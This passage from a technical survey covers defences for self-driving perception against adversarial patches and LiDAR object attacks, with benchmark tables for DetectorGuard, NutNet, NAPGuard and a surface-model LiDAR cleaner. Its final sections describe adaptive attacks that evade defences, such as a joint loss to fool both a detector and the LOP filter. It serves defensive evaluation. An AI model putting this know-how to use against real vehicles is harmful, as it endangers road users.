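Certified recall is the share of all real objects that pass the test. The table shows results for YOLOv4 on KITTI's camera images and on two collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC and COCO. A "far" patch is at least 8 grid cells from the object, a "close" patch is nearer, and an "over" patch lies on the object. Xiang and Mittal set the detector's confidence threshold so that its ordinary recall was 80% on PASCAL VOC and KITTI and 60% on COCO.

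| | PASCAL VOC | COCO | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified recall, far patch | 24.6% | 10.1% | 30.6% |
| Certified recall, close patch | 18.6% | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| Certified recall, patch over the object | 7.5% | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| Clean images with a false alert | 4.0% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Clean AP without DetectorGuard | 92.9% | 73.6% | 93.1% |
| Clean AP with DetectorGuard | 92.4% | 73.4% | 92.4% |

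On KITTI, the guarantee is nearly useless against the standard hiding attack on cameras, in which a pedestrian carries the patch, because it covers only about 2% of objects. The other 98% have not been proved safe, but they may still be hard to hide, since an object fails the test if even one patch position might work.

Small objects explain much of this. An object 64 pixels wide and high touches about 144 features, and a patch on top of it can corrupt 64 of them. About three-quarters of the objects in KITTI are smaller than that, and 44.6% are smaller than the patch. Large objects do much better, with about 60% of the dogs in PASCAL VOC certifiably safe from a close patch.

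More patches can weaken the guarantee further. In a trial on 50 images, with a hypothetical base detector that makes no errors on clean images, a second patch of the same size reduced certified recall from 8.7% to 3.1% for patches over the object but made no difference for distant patches.

Clean AP drops by less than 1 percentage point on all three datasets, but AP is a poor guide to how disruptive the alerts would be in a car. A false alert on 1.7% of images means about one every six seconds at ten images per second, although in practice the alerts would probably come in bursts. In *ObjectSeeker*, Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022) later measured rates of 1.4% to 5.2% with newer detectors. The rate also rises with the base detector's confidence threshold, because raising the threshold to remove false boxes leaves more objectness without a matching box.

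Running time is less of a problem. On KITTI, the base detector takes 55.8 milliseconds per image and the predictor takes 44.6. Together they take 56.2 milliseconds when run in parallel on two GPUs, and about 101 milliseconds on one.

### Why a weak classifier costs so little accuracy

Small receptive fields make a classifier harder to attack but also less accurate, because each feature is computed from only a small part of the image. In their survey of patch defences, *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) report that such classifiers reach around 50% to 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, compared with over 80% for the best ordinary classifiers. A detector built from a classifier with small receptive fields would miss many objects even without an attack.

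DetectorGuard avoids this because it ignores the objects that the predictor misses. If the base detector reports a dog and the map shows nothing there, DetectorGuard keeps the dog's box. On clean images, the predictor does harm only when it marks background as an object, which causes a false alert. The builder can therefore set the thresholds high to make false marks rare, and accept that the predictor will miss many real objects.

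The drawback is weaker protection. Suppose an image set contains 100 objects, and the base detector finds 95 of them while the predictor finds 60. With no attack, the system still reports 95. Under attack, at most 60 of the objects can trigger an alert, and the other 40 are as easy to hide as before. Lowering the threshold would protect more objects but cause more false alerts.

When the detector reports a box but the classifier detects no objectness in it, DetectorGuard keeps the box, whereas LOP deletes it. DetectorGuard therefore does nothing against appearing attacks. Xiang and Mittal suggest adding a second robust classifier that re-examines each box and discards those it labels as background. That would stop some forged objects, but it would also bring back the risk of deleting real ones.

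### What a car can do with an alert

DetectorGuard is designed to output the alert instead of the bounding boxes, so the planner loses the correct detections too. Xiang and Mittal suggest that the car hand control back to the driver. This works only if a driver is paying attention, and it is impractical if alerts come every few seconds.

Driverless cars need another fallback. A UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). If a system relies on a person to take over and that person does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe, controlled state, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary of the rules by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. Stopping is a reasonable response to a rare and credible alert, but a needless stop on a motorway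 is itself a hazard.

A builder could make the alert more useful by also sending the planner the base detector's boxes and the position of the leftover cluster. The cluster gives a rough direction but no class, outline or distance. If LiDAR returns from that direction supplied the distance, the car could slow down for a cluster in its lane and carry on past one on the pavement. Xiang and Mittal did not test this.

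Alerts are easier to justify if they also catch ordinary failures. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a module trained to predict when a detector has missed a person, with no attacker involved. The module compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and raises an alert when the two diverge. It was set to flag 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone. On the COCO images it did not flag, the detector's recall for people was 84.5%, compared with 64.3% over all images.

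The module raised recall by rejecting many of the images in which the detector had missed someone, not by finding more people. Each rejection is an alert that the car must handle. On unusual images, such as sketches, cartoons and scenes in bad weather, recall averaged 34.2%, barely above the 32.8% of a simple nearest-neighbour method.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) uses three measures that would suit any of these modules: the safety gained, the hazard that remains, and the availability lost. A seller who reports only the safety gained leaves out how often the car will stop unnecessarily.

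### Forcing alerts on purpose

An attacker can trigger alerts deliberately. Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that if a defence only detects attacks, the attacker can force the model to raise alerts constantly and never give a prediction.

DetectorGuard looks especially easy to exploit in this way, because it limits how far a patch can lower a score but not how far a patch can raise one. A patch corrupts an 8 by 8 block of features, and the windows that overlap this block together cover 22 by 22 cells. If the attacker raises the scores enough, all 484 cells could pass the threshold. That is about a fifth of the map and far more than a cluster needs. A poster beside the road might be enough to trigger an alert. A hiding attack that DetectorGuard catches also causes an alert, so if the car responds by stopping, the attacker has achieved much the same result as with a forged car.

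A different kind of certificate can cover this case, which the theorem doesn't. *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) runs two image classifiers, each of which can sometimes prove that no patch will change its label. The system warns when the two disagree or when either fails its own internal check. If both can prove this for an image and they agree on the label, no patch of the assumed size can change the label or cause a warning. With the paper's best model, this guarantee held for 44.68% of images in ImageNet and 78.75% in CIFAR-10, a much simpler dataset.

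CrossCert gives one label per image, so it would need substantial changes to work for a detector. Without a certificate like CrossCert's, a builder has to assume that an attacker can trigger alerts at will, and choose a response that is safe even when the alert is false. Slowing down gradually meets that condition better than an emergency stop.

### Disagreement between two vision tasks

Many driving systems already run several vision models on the same image, and an attack on one may not affect another in the same way. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) uses this to detect attacks by comparing the outputs of an object detector and an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object pixel by pixel. *AD²* (2026) applies a similar idea to cameras with overlapping views and to successive images.

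A box and an outlined object match if they have the same label and overlap sufficiently, for example with an IoU above 0.5. If M is the number of matches, and the two models report D and S objects, the consistency score works out as

C = 2M / (D + S)

Suppose the detector detects nine objects, the segmentation model finds ten, and eight match. C is then 16/19, or 0.84. If an attack changes the detector's output so that only two match, C falls to 4/19, or 0.21. The module raises an alert when C is below a threshold.

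Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 street images, using an attack that adds faint noise to the whole image. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a random clean image scores higher than a random attacked one. The AUC was above 85% for every pair and reached 99.9% for the best.

Surprisingly, the best pairs had similar architectures. An attack on one Faster R-CNN detector cut its mAP from 30.2 to 0.18 and that of a closely related segmentation model from 19.8 to 1.5. Both models failed, but their false detections differed, so C fell almost to zero. When the models were less alike, the second often kept working, and more of the outputs still matched.

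An adaptive attack that fools both models while pushing their outputs to agree raised the average C from about 0.1 to 0.52, compared with 0.91 on clean images. The AUC was still 0.95 at the strongest setting reported. The mAP figures for this test match those of a less similar pair of models, so the test doesn't show how well the best pair would resist the attack.

A more serious weakness is that C describes the whole image. Suppose both models find the same ten objects, and an attack then hides one pedestrian from the detector alone. C is 18/19, or 0.95, which is higher than the clean-image average of 0.91. The noise attack is much easier to notice than an attack on one person because it disrupts detections all over the image. The module could instead raise an alert for every unmatched object, as DetectorGuard does for every leftover cluster. But an average of 0.91 means that roughly one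 output in eleven has no match even on clean images, so most busy streets would trigger an alert.

Chen and colleagues ran one physical test of a hiding attack. They drove a car with a front camera towards a printed stop sign designed to fool the detector. The detector missed the sign at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation model still found it, and the module raised an alert in real time. A stop sign with few other objects around it is a favourable case for this score. The software logged the alert but did not pass it to the driving system, so the test does not show how the car should respond.

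They also compared their module with RobustDet, a method that redesigns and retrains the detector to resist attack. Their figures for a Faster R-CNN detector were:

| | Consistency module | RobustDet |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on attacked images | 99.9% | 19% |
| Detector's clean mAP | 30.2 | 19.8 |
| Detector's mAP under attack | 0.18 | 6.2 |
| Model size | 350 MB | 643 MB |
| Images per second | 20 | 11 |

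The success rates measure different things. The module succeeds if it flags the image, but RobustDet has the much harder task of producing output that agrees well enough with the true objects. Chen and colleagues adapted RobustDet to this detector themselves, and they concede that better training settings might improve it. Still, losing a third of the clean mAP is a strong argument against the retrained detector as it stands. Under attack, the module alerts the car but leaves it with almost no correct boxes. RobustDet gives the car some correct boxes but no warning that the rest are missing.

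## Cleaning the input so that the detector can see again

After an alert, the planner still has no box for the hidden object. An input cleaner can supply one by removing the data that misled the detector, if the sensor recorded enough of the object.

Many hiding attacks meet that condition because they add misleading data and leave the object in view. An attacker can make a LiDAR detector miss a parked car by putting a printed shape on its roof or hanging boards around it. The laser beams still hit the car, so its points are still in the point cloud. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built an input cleaner for this kind of attack in *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving*.

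### Separating a car from the objects around it

An attacker can use objects of almost any shape and size, so a module trained to recognise them would always be a step behind. Vehicles vary much less. Zhang and colleagues therefore model the vehicle and treat everything outside it as suspect. Their cleaner works in three steps:

1. It removes the road surface from the scan, groups the remaining points ahead of the car with DBSCAN, and picks the cluster whose shape is most like a vehicle. If the detector reports no vehicle there, the cluster is suspicious.
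2. A neural network estimates the surface of the vehicle inside the cluster and outputs it as a set of points.
3. The cleaner deletes every point in the cluster that lies too far from this surface. The detector then processes the cleaned cloud.

For a point x in the cluster, the distance in step 3 is

d = min ‖x − y‖²

where the minimum is over the points y of the estimated surface. The cleaner deletes x if d exceeds a threshold T, which training set at 0.08. Because d is a squared distance, the actual cut-off is √0.08, or about 28 cm if the coordinates are in metres.

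The estimated surface never enters the point cloud. If the network mistakes a hedge for a car, the detector still has to recognise a car in the hedge's own points, so a bad estimate is less likely to produce a false detection.

The network has two output branches, one producing 512 surface points and the other 128. The cleaner uses the 512-point surface only when the cluster has more than 256 points, because on sparser clusters that branch sometimes placed points outside the real vehicle, which would keep the cleaner from deleting the attacker's points.

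The sparse surface limits how strict the threshold can be. Suppose 128 points cover 8 square metres of visible bodywork in a regular grid. Neighbouring points are then 25 cm apart, and a real point in the middle of a grid square is 18 cm from the nearest grid point, so its d is 0.03. A threshold below that would delete real points even if the estimate were perfect. Zhang and colleagues tried values from 0.04 to 0.12 and found that 0.08 worked best overall.

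The cut-off also leaves part of the attacker's object in place. In one of the attacks, a ball 80 cm across sits on the car's roof. If the estimated surface includes the roof, about 35% of the ball's surface is within 28 cm of the roof and remains. The detector usually recovers anyway, so the cleaning evidently doesn't have to be complete.

### Training the surface and the threshold together

The best threshold, T, depends on how accurate the surface is, and the most useful surface depends on T, so Zhang and colleagues train the two in alternation. They adjust the network with T fixed, then adjust T with the network fixed, and repeat until neither changes much. The training data are KITTI scans of real vehicles with attack objects inserted, so the correct label of every point is known.

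The loss has three parts:

- The classification loss is the squared error in labelling each point as vehicle (0) or attack object (1). A hard cut-off gives training no gradient to follow, so the predicted label is a smooth curve, 1/(1 + exp(−μ(d − T))), where μ sets the steepness. It equals 0.5 at the threshold and approaches 1 far beyond it.
- The Chamfer loss compares the estimated surface with the true one in both directions. The one-way version used in the LOP pilot study would not penalise a surface that covered only the car's bumper.
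- The shape loss compares local curvature. For each point and its neighbours, it measures how far they spread in the three main directions and takes the smallest spread as a share of the total. The share is 0 on a flat door and larger at a sharp edge.

### How often the hidden car comes back

Zhang and colleagues tested four attacks against PIXOR, a LiDAR detector that works on a view from above, using scans from KITTI. For each attack and distance range, they took 60 scans in which the attack had succeeded. The last four columns give the share of these scans in which PIXOR found the car in the cleaned cloud, so the undefended detector would have scored zero in all of them.

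| Attack | What the attacker adds | Undefended recall, all scans | 10–20 m | 20–30 m | 30–40 m | 40–50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvObj | Printed shape on the roof | 25.6% | 91.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 88.3% |
| AE-Morpher | Printed shape that suits LiDAR scanning better | 16.0% | 95.0% | 90.0% | 91.7% | 93.3% |
| AdvLoc | Boards hung from drones near the car | 14.0% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 91.7% | 90.0% |
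| BALiDAR | Ball on the roof that triggers a backdoor | 11.0% | 90.0% | 88.3% | 93.3% | 91.7% |

The best and worst results, 95.0% and 88.3%, differ by only four scans out of 60, which is too few to show that one attack is harder to undo than another. Processing took about 0.056 seconds per scan, including the detector. With PointPillars in place of PIXOR, the cleaner recovered 86.7% to 91.7% of cars hidden by AdvLoc and took about 0.031 seconds.

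On a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for vehicles and robots, the times rose to 0.12 seconds with PIXOR and 0.09 with PointPillars. Zhang and colleagues describe both times as real-time, but the PIXOR time exceeds the 0.1 seconds available per scan when a LiDAR scans ten times per second.

### Slower and narrower alternatives

Most of the same team had earlier built RLDef, a cleaner described in *An Online Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024). RLDef also starts from a suspicious cluster, but it then uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions work, to search for the points to delete. This has the advantage of locating the attacker's objects, which helps investigators. However, the search is slow, and it assumes that the attacker used no more objects than necessary, although a cautious attacker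 might well add extra ones.

Smoothing evens out the irregular surfaces of specially shaped objects. Shadow detection, a 2022 method by Hau and Demetriou, searches for hidden objects by their shadows.

| Method | Hidden cars found | Time per scan | Distance covered at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface model | 88.3–95.0% | 0.054–0.058 s | 0.8 m |
| RLDef | 75.0–88.3% | 2.1–3.2 s | 29–44 m |
| Smoothing | 4.0–11.7% | 0.28–0.29 s | 4 m |
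| Shadow detection | 83.3% | 17.1–18.2 s | 238–253 m |

The first two rows cover all four attacks, but the last two cover only AdvLoc and BALiDAR. This is unfair to smoothing, which was designed for the special shapes used in the other two attacks, because AdvLoc and BALiDAR use ordinary objects. Against these two attacks, shadow detection found slightly more hidden cars than RLDef did, but it finishes well after the car using it has passed or hit the obstacle. The RLDef paper cites an even longer average of 36.5 seconds per scene. Shadow detection also reveals only that an obstacle exists, while a cleaner lets the detector report a car with a position and size.

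### Unfamiliar attacks and unfamiliar vehicles

If the network has learned the shape of vehicles, it should also work against attack objects that were not in its training data. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on two of the attacks and tested it on the other two, it still recovered 86.7% to 91.7% of the cars.

A harder test used no real attacks in training. Instead, the network learned to separate vehicles from random clusters of points inserted into clean scans. Against AdvLoc, the version trained with larger clusters recovered 90.0% of cars at 10 to 20 metres and 76.7% at 40 to 50 metres. With smaller clusters, the figures were 85.0% and 71.6%. This is the best evidence that the approach doesn't depend on knowing the attack, at least at short range. By contrast, adversarial training has reduced the success of such attacks only marginally, according to Zhang and colleagues.

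The cleaner also worked on real roads with a 32-beam LiDAR. It recovered a parked saloon car in 86.7% to 93.3% of attacked scans, although KITTI doesn't contain that car. It did about as well when the hidden car was moving at 25 or 40 km/h. After Zhang and colleagues added scans of an SUV and a van to the training data, it recovered the SUV in 93.3% of attacked scans but the van in only 80.0%. Results will probably be worse for lorries, buses and trailers unless the training data includes plenty of them.

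In a test with another car driving past, the rate was 90.0%, but the reported time was 0.442 seconds, almost ten times as long as in the other road tests. The time may be a misprint. If it isn't, the cleaner could be too slow in traffic.

The attacker can also put an object between the two vehicles to block some of the beams. The cleaner still recovered 86.7% of the cars in that test. As the object grows, fewer of the car's own points remain, until there are too few to recover the car.

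### Objects that the cleaner may invent or erase

Roadside objects can also form clusters with no reported vehicle. To test whether the cleaner would make the detector mistake them for vehicles, Zhang and colleagues drove a simulated car at 25 km/h past four kinds of object. The detector reported a false vehicle in 2.1% of scans with a bus shelter, 1.3% with a billboard, 1.1% with a traffic barricade and none with a traffic drum. Some of these errors might have occurred even without the cleaner.

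These rates are low but not negligible. The car started about 35 metres from the object and took about five seconds to reach it. At ten scans per second, that is 50 scans, so a 2.1% rate produces about one phantom car per bus shelter. A tracker that requires three detections in a row would usually ignore it, provided that false detections don't cluster in consecutive scans.

Deleting the wrong points could be more dangerous, and the experiments didn't measure it. Suppose the detector misses a parked van, without any attack, while someone is loading it. DBSCAN may put the person and the van in one cluster. The cleaner would then delete the person's points as an attack, because they are more than 28 cm from the van's surface. The detector would now find the van but miss the person. A builder could avoid this by running the detector on both the original and the cleaned point cloud and keeping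 the boxes from both.

The attacker's objects are solid, unlike mirror phantoms. The vehicle shouldn't hit a board beside a parked car, so the occupancy grid should receive the original point cloud.

### Two ways to find a printed patch

If a module covers the printed patch in a camera image with a plain colour, the detector can often find the person again. The difficult part is finding the patch, and two of the best methods do this in opposite ways.

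In *NAPGuard*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the detector YOLOv5 to detect a single class, "patch". They focused mainly on naturalistic patches, which resemble ordinary pictures, such as a dog printed on a T-shirt. They argue that the harmful part of a patch is mostly in its fine detail, which in naturalistic patches blends in with the surroundings.

Their training therefore uses each image twice, once as it is and once sharpened. Sharpening strengthens the fine detail everywhere, so even an ordinary patch stands out less. The loss combines three terms:

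0.6 × (error on the normal image) + 0.4 × (error on the sharpened image) + 10 × (difference between their feature maps)

When NAPGuard processes a new image, it also blurs the regions with the most coarse detail. The blurring adds little to the gain from the new training. On Wu and colleagues' own test set, the new training alone raised the AP for finding patches from 76.84% to 91.89%, and adding the blurring raised it to 92.24%. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether removing the patches would let the detector find the hidden people again.

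Zheng and colleagues describe NutNet as an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Its developers split images into pieces and trained it so that it can rebuild only clean pieces. Where the rebuilt image differs too much from the original, NutNet treats the area as a patch and fills it with grey.

NAPGuard may miss a patch unlike any in its training data, while NutNet may mistake an unusual but harmless background for a patch. For LiDAR, the same trade-off exists between the networks trained on labelled ghosts and LOP.

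### Nine cleaners on the same images

Until 2025, developers tested such methods with different patches, sizes and detectors, so their results were hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues tested 11 defences against 13 attacks on 11 detectors. Eight of the attacks had a separate patch for each detector and the other five had six between them, for a total of 94 patches and 94,000 images. In the hiding tests, the researchers attached a patch to every labelled person.

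Nine of the defences are cleaners. The table gives AP for detecting people, averaged over the detectors. "Worst" is the lowest result for any detector against the eight attacks that supplied a patch for every detector. Some cleaners did much worse against other attacks.

| Defence | How it finds patches | Clean AP | Mean AP under attack | Worst | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.70% | 30.74% | – | – |
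| NutNet | Parts that an autoencoder rebuilds badly | 89.41% | 76.53% | 55.79% | 71 ms |
| PAD | Regions unlike their surroundings | 91.41% | 76.12% | 40.99% | about 30 s |
| NAPGuard | Trained patch detector | 92.68% | 75.94% | 46.93% | 459 ms |
| LGS | Abrupt changes between pixels | 86.64% | 71.58% | 29.55% | 832 ms |
| Adyolo | Extra "patch" class in a YOLO detector | 92.69% | 63.12% | 26.59% | 62 ms |
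| SAC | Network that outlines patches | 92.70% | 60.88% | 20.62% | 44 ms |
| Jedi | Regions with high entropy (disorder) | 87.86% | 58.85% | 18.96% | 3,419 ms |
| Zmask | Unusually strong responses inside a network | 90.99% | 56.71% | 6.43% | 417 ms |
| DIFFender | Image generator guided by text | 86.55% | 56.23% | 11.98% | 12,240 ms |

The three best methods recover almost three-quarters of the AP lost to the patches. Of these, only NutNet is fast enough for a moving vehicle, and its worst-case result is also much better than the other two's.

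However, averages over 11 detectors can mislead someone who uses only one. YOLOv7's mean AP under attack was 63.66% with NutNet, slightly below the 65.14% it achieved with no defence. NutNet also reduced its clean AP from 95.58% to 87.20%. NAPGuard raised YOLOv7's mean AP under attack to 77.74% and left its clean AP unchanged.

Person AP also misses some of the damage a cleaner does. If the cleaner paints over a traffic light, person AP stays the same. *False Positives Matter* (2026) criticises evaluations of patch removal, arguing that wrongly marked regions can make an image much less usable while the main metrics still look good. A driving system needs to be evaluated on clean AP for every class it depends on.

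### Why the best patch finder is not the best defence

NutNet stopped more attacks than NAPGuard even though it located patches less accurately, sometimes much less. On AdvPatch, a well-known attack on person detectors, the areas NAPGuard marked had an IoU of 65% with the true patches, compared with 21% for NutNet, yet person AP after cleaning was similar, at 74.36% with NAPGuard and 72.32% with NutNet.

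IoU penalises errors that may not matter to the detector. Suppose a patch covers 1,000 pixels. A cleaner that marks the whole patch plus 4,000 pixels of empty wall removes the patch, but its IoU is only 1,000/5,000, or 0.2. A cleaner that marks only 700 pixels of the patch has an IoU of 0.7, but the remaining 300 pixels may still hide the person from the detector. The mask mainly needs to disable the patch without covering too much of the person.

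Larger patches show the same mismatch. Cleaners located them more accurately but recovered fewer people, probably because a large patch hides more of the body from the detector. The choice of filling matters much less. Black worked somewhat better than grey, and reconstructing the hidden pixels gave mixed results, so there is little reason to attempt it.

Zheng and colleagues also photographed 30 printed patches at different distances, angles and light levels. Methods that did well on digital images generally did well on these photos too. PAD was an exception because it often misidentified people as patches and removed them.

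### Patches unlike the training examples

Naturalistic patches were the hardest to clean up, though they were also much weaker attacks. With no defence, person AP was still 71.23% on images with patches from DM-NAP, which makes them with an image generator. NAPGuard raised person AP by only 2.78 points, to 74.01%, even though it had found DM-NAP patches with an AP of 98.66% in Wu and colleagues' own tests.

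Zheng and colleagues dispute the idea behind NAPGuard's training. They found little difference between the fine detail of naturalistic and ordinary patches. The two kinds did differ on a measure of overall visual similarity, with ordinary patches mostly resembling one another and naturalistic ones farther from the rest. A patch from the TC-EGA attack on YOLOv2 supports their explanation that patches get past NAPGuard by being unlike the others. It isn't naturalistic, but it is unlike most other patches and also got past NAPGuard.

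If unfamiliarity is the problem, more varied training data should help, and it did. Zheng and colleagues retrained three cleaners on their own dataset and tested them on two attacks that they had left out of it:

| Cleaner | AdvCloak, before → after | AdvTshirt, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4.17% → 71.29% | 34.27% → 64.47% |
| Adyolo | 18.29% → 22.36% | 8.19% → 37.53% |
| NAPGuard | 52.21% → 73.16% | 50.21% → 70.89% |

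Quantity and variety both matter. Retraining NAPGuard on Apricot, an older dataset of only 1,011 images, reduced its AdvCloak result to 43.85%.

*Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (Wang, Ni and colleagues) adds tiny and irregular patches to the list of difficult cases. In the benchmark, irregular outlines alone did not seriously hinder the best methods. NutNet kept person AP at about 83% against round, dog-shaped and cartoon patches, and NAPGuard kept it between 74% and 77% even though it marks only rectangles.

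The same cleaners can also stop appearing attacks, which make a detector report an object that isn't there. Zheng and colleagues took images without people and added a patch that imitates a person. PAD and NutNet reduced the AP for the false person to zero on all six detectors tested. Adyolo hardly helped, and it made the results worse on most of the detectors, because its patch finder still recognised people and classified the patch as a person.

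### When the attacker designs the patch around the cleaner

For the adaptive tests, Zheng and colleagues reused the attacks that the SAC, Zmask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet papers had used against their own methods, and wrote new ones for the rest. For NAPGuard and Adyolo, they added the patch finder's output to the attack's loss, so that the patch would both fool the detector and evade the cleaner. For LGS, which looks for abrupt changes between pixels, they rewarded smooth patches.

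SAC failed badly, and LGS was also easy to bypass. PAD lost little effectiveness. DIFFender resisted better than NutNet because its image generator works partly at random, so its behavior varies and is harder to attack. Zmask and Jedi also resisted attack because they look for properties that patches seem to need, such as disorder in the image. An attacker who suppresses those properties also weakens the patch.

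A better attack might do more damage to PAD than the one Zheng and colleagues used. They could not calculate gradients through its large segmentation model, so they attacked PAD indirectly, by making the patch blend in with its surroundings. The methods that resisted best are also hard to use in a car, because PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, and DIFFender, Zmask and Jedi restored the detection of relatively few people even under ordinary attacks.

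Zhang and colleagues did not test their LiDAR cleaner against an attacker who knew about it. An obvious attack would be to exploit its 28 cm cut-off with an object that sits close to the bodywork.

### Certified defences on the same test

The last two defences in the benchmark have mathematical guarantees. DetectorGuard, described in the previous section, raises alerts. ObjectSeeker masks different parts of the image in turn, so that some masked copies no longer contain the patch, and combines the detections from all the copies. Zheng and colleagues tested both defences on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN against one attack, T-SEA. The table gives person AP.

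| Defence | One patch, YOLOv3 | One patch, Faster R-CNN | Two patches, YOLOv3 | Two patches, Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 43.7% | 29.8% | 41.0% |
| DetectorGuard | 68.5% | 70.6% | 68.3% | 70.0% |
| ObjectSeeker | 69.2% | 71.5% | 68.9% | 71.0% |
| NAPGuard | 87.4% | 85.9% | 85.2% | 84.1% |
| NutNet | 87.4% | 86.1% | 84.0% | 83.6% |

The cleaners score 13 to 19 points higher, but T-SEA wasn't designed to evade any of these defences. A certificate covers every possible patch within its limits, including patches designed around the defence, and an average over known patches doesn't measure that protection. DetectorGuard's figures are also hard to interpret, because it outputs alerts and Zheng and colleagues don't explain how they converted them into AP. ObjectSeeker is less practical because the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of patches it must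 allow for, and an attacker can print a second patch for almost nothing.

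## Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

DetectorGuard's certificate holds no matter what the attacker knows. LOP and most other plug-in modules have no certificate, so the only way to learn how well they resist an informed attacker is to attack them. Such a test can reveal a weakness, but a module that passes may still fail against a better attack.

### Defences that failed better tests

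*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences for image classifiers from a single conference. Most attacks use the gradient to find the small change to the input that does the most damage. Seven of the defences appeared strong because they included steps, such as rounding or added randomness, that made the gradient useless. The attacks stalled, although harmful inputs still existed. After working around those steps, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. The remaining two defences used adversarial training.

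By 2020, developers knew that they should test against adaptive attacks, but many did it badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry (2020) got past all thirteen defences they examined, even though the developers had tried to test them adaptively. A paper that reports an adaptive test therefore still needs to show that the attack was a good one.

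### Attacking the detector and the filter together

Against a detector protected by LOP, a forged car succeeds only if the detector reports it and the filter keeps it. Let c be the detector's confidence in the forged car, t the confidence threshold, s the share of positive pillars and B the share that LOP requires. The attacker needs c > t and s > B, and can search for points that minimise

max(0, t − c) + λ × max(0, B − s)

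Each term drops to zero once its condition is met (in practice with a small margin), so the search concentrates on whichever condition still fails. The weight λ balances the terms. A search with one value of λ can get stuck, so an evaluator should try several values, as well as very different approaches. One is to start with the points of a real car, which already pass the filter, and remove points until the rest fit the attacker's budget.

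LOP's votes cause the problem that Athalye and colleagues described. Because LOP rounds each pillar's probability p to 0 or 1, moving a point slightly usually changes no vote, and the gradient is zero. The evaluator can replace the rounding with a smooth curve:

vote ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−k(p − 0.5)))

With steepness k = 20, a pillar at p = 0.40 counts as 0.12 of a vote and a pillar at 0.45 as 0.27. This difference gives the search a measure of progress, even though the real vote is 0 in both cases. The evaluator uses the smooth version only to find the points, then runs the original filter to decide whether the attack worked.

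The attacker can also exploit the vote in two ways. A car with ten pillars needs only six positive ones at B = 0.5, so the attacker can ignore the four that are hardest to make positive. The detector's box also depends on the injected points, so the attacker may be able to place them so that the box touches fewer pillars. An attack that only tries to raise every pillar's score does neither.

Finally, the evaluator should vary the attacker's budget and plot the ASR against it. Athalye and colleagues recommend checking that a larger budget never makes the attack less successful, and that an attack without any limit succeeds almost every time. Against LOP, an unlimited attacker could insert a complete recording of a real car. If the evaluator's attack still fails with no limit, the attack is flawed.

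The method of attack matters as much as the budget. In *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack*, which hides cars by disturbing one-degree wedges of the LiDAR's view, PointPillars' recall fell to zero when the attacker disturbed the 30 most influential wedges. An attacker who chose wedges at random needed 50 to get the same result. An evaluator who tried only random wedges would therefore have overestimated the detector's robustness.

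### LOP's own adaptive test

Xiao and colleagues tested LOP against an attacker who knows the design and all the parameters of both the detector and LOP. They adapted only the random-points attack, changing it to raise the detector's confidence and LOP's score at the same time. The adapted attack also takes many small gradient steps (a method known as PGD) instead of the original's single large one.

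The last two columns of the table give the share of successful forgeries that LOP removed.

| Detector | Classifier in LOP | ASR without LOP | ASR, B = 0.5 | ASR, B = 0.6 | Removed, B = 0.5 | Removed, B = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | PointNet | 45.61% | 22.17% | 16.17% | 51% | 65% |
| PointPillars | DGCNN | 44.78% | 17.11% | 12.53% | 62% | 72% |
| PointRCNN | PointNet | 8.78% | 5.14% | 4.42% | 41% | 50% |
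| PointRCNN | DGCNN | 8.56% | 3.86% | 3.25% | 55% | 62% |
| PV-RCNN | PointNet | 12.58% | 6.42% | 5.58% | 49% | 56% |
| PV-RCNN | DGCNN | 12.53% | 6.58% | 5.83% | 47% | 53% |

In the adaptive test, LOP removed 55% of the forgeries on average. Its headline result against ordinary attacks was at least 70% in most cases. Only one of the twelve adaptive settings reached that level, and it is the one quoted in the paper's text, a fall "from 45% to 12%". The comparison is rough because the headline result covers three attacks and the adaptive test covers only one. Still, LOP clearly remained useful against an informed attacker, though less so than against ordinary attacks.

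The PointRCNN rows provide little evidence for or against the defence. The attack failed against the undefended detector in 91% of attempts, so it was probably a weak attack on that detector.

The attack cut PV-RCNN's precision from 73% to 28%, so false boxes rose from about 0.4 to 2.6 for each correct one. An ASR of under 13% seems too low to explain so many. Perhaps most of them appeared where they didn't count as successful attacks. LOP restored precision to 60–64%, so it removed most of the false boxes.

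With PV-RCNN and PointNet, raising the threshold B from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered the ASR by less than 1 percentage point but reduced AP from 69.27% to 66.39%. The stricter filter must have deleted more real cars, as it did on clean data.

### Whether the attacker's two goals conflict

Xiao and colleagues suggest that LOP may have held up because the attacker's two goals are orthogonal and so hard to pursue together. The geometry doesn't support this well. Each goal has a direction of change that helps it most. If the angle between the two directions is θ, a step halfway between them makes cos(θ/2) times as much progress towards each goal as an equally long step devoted to that goal alone.

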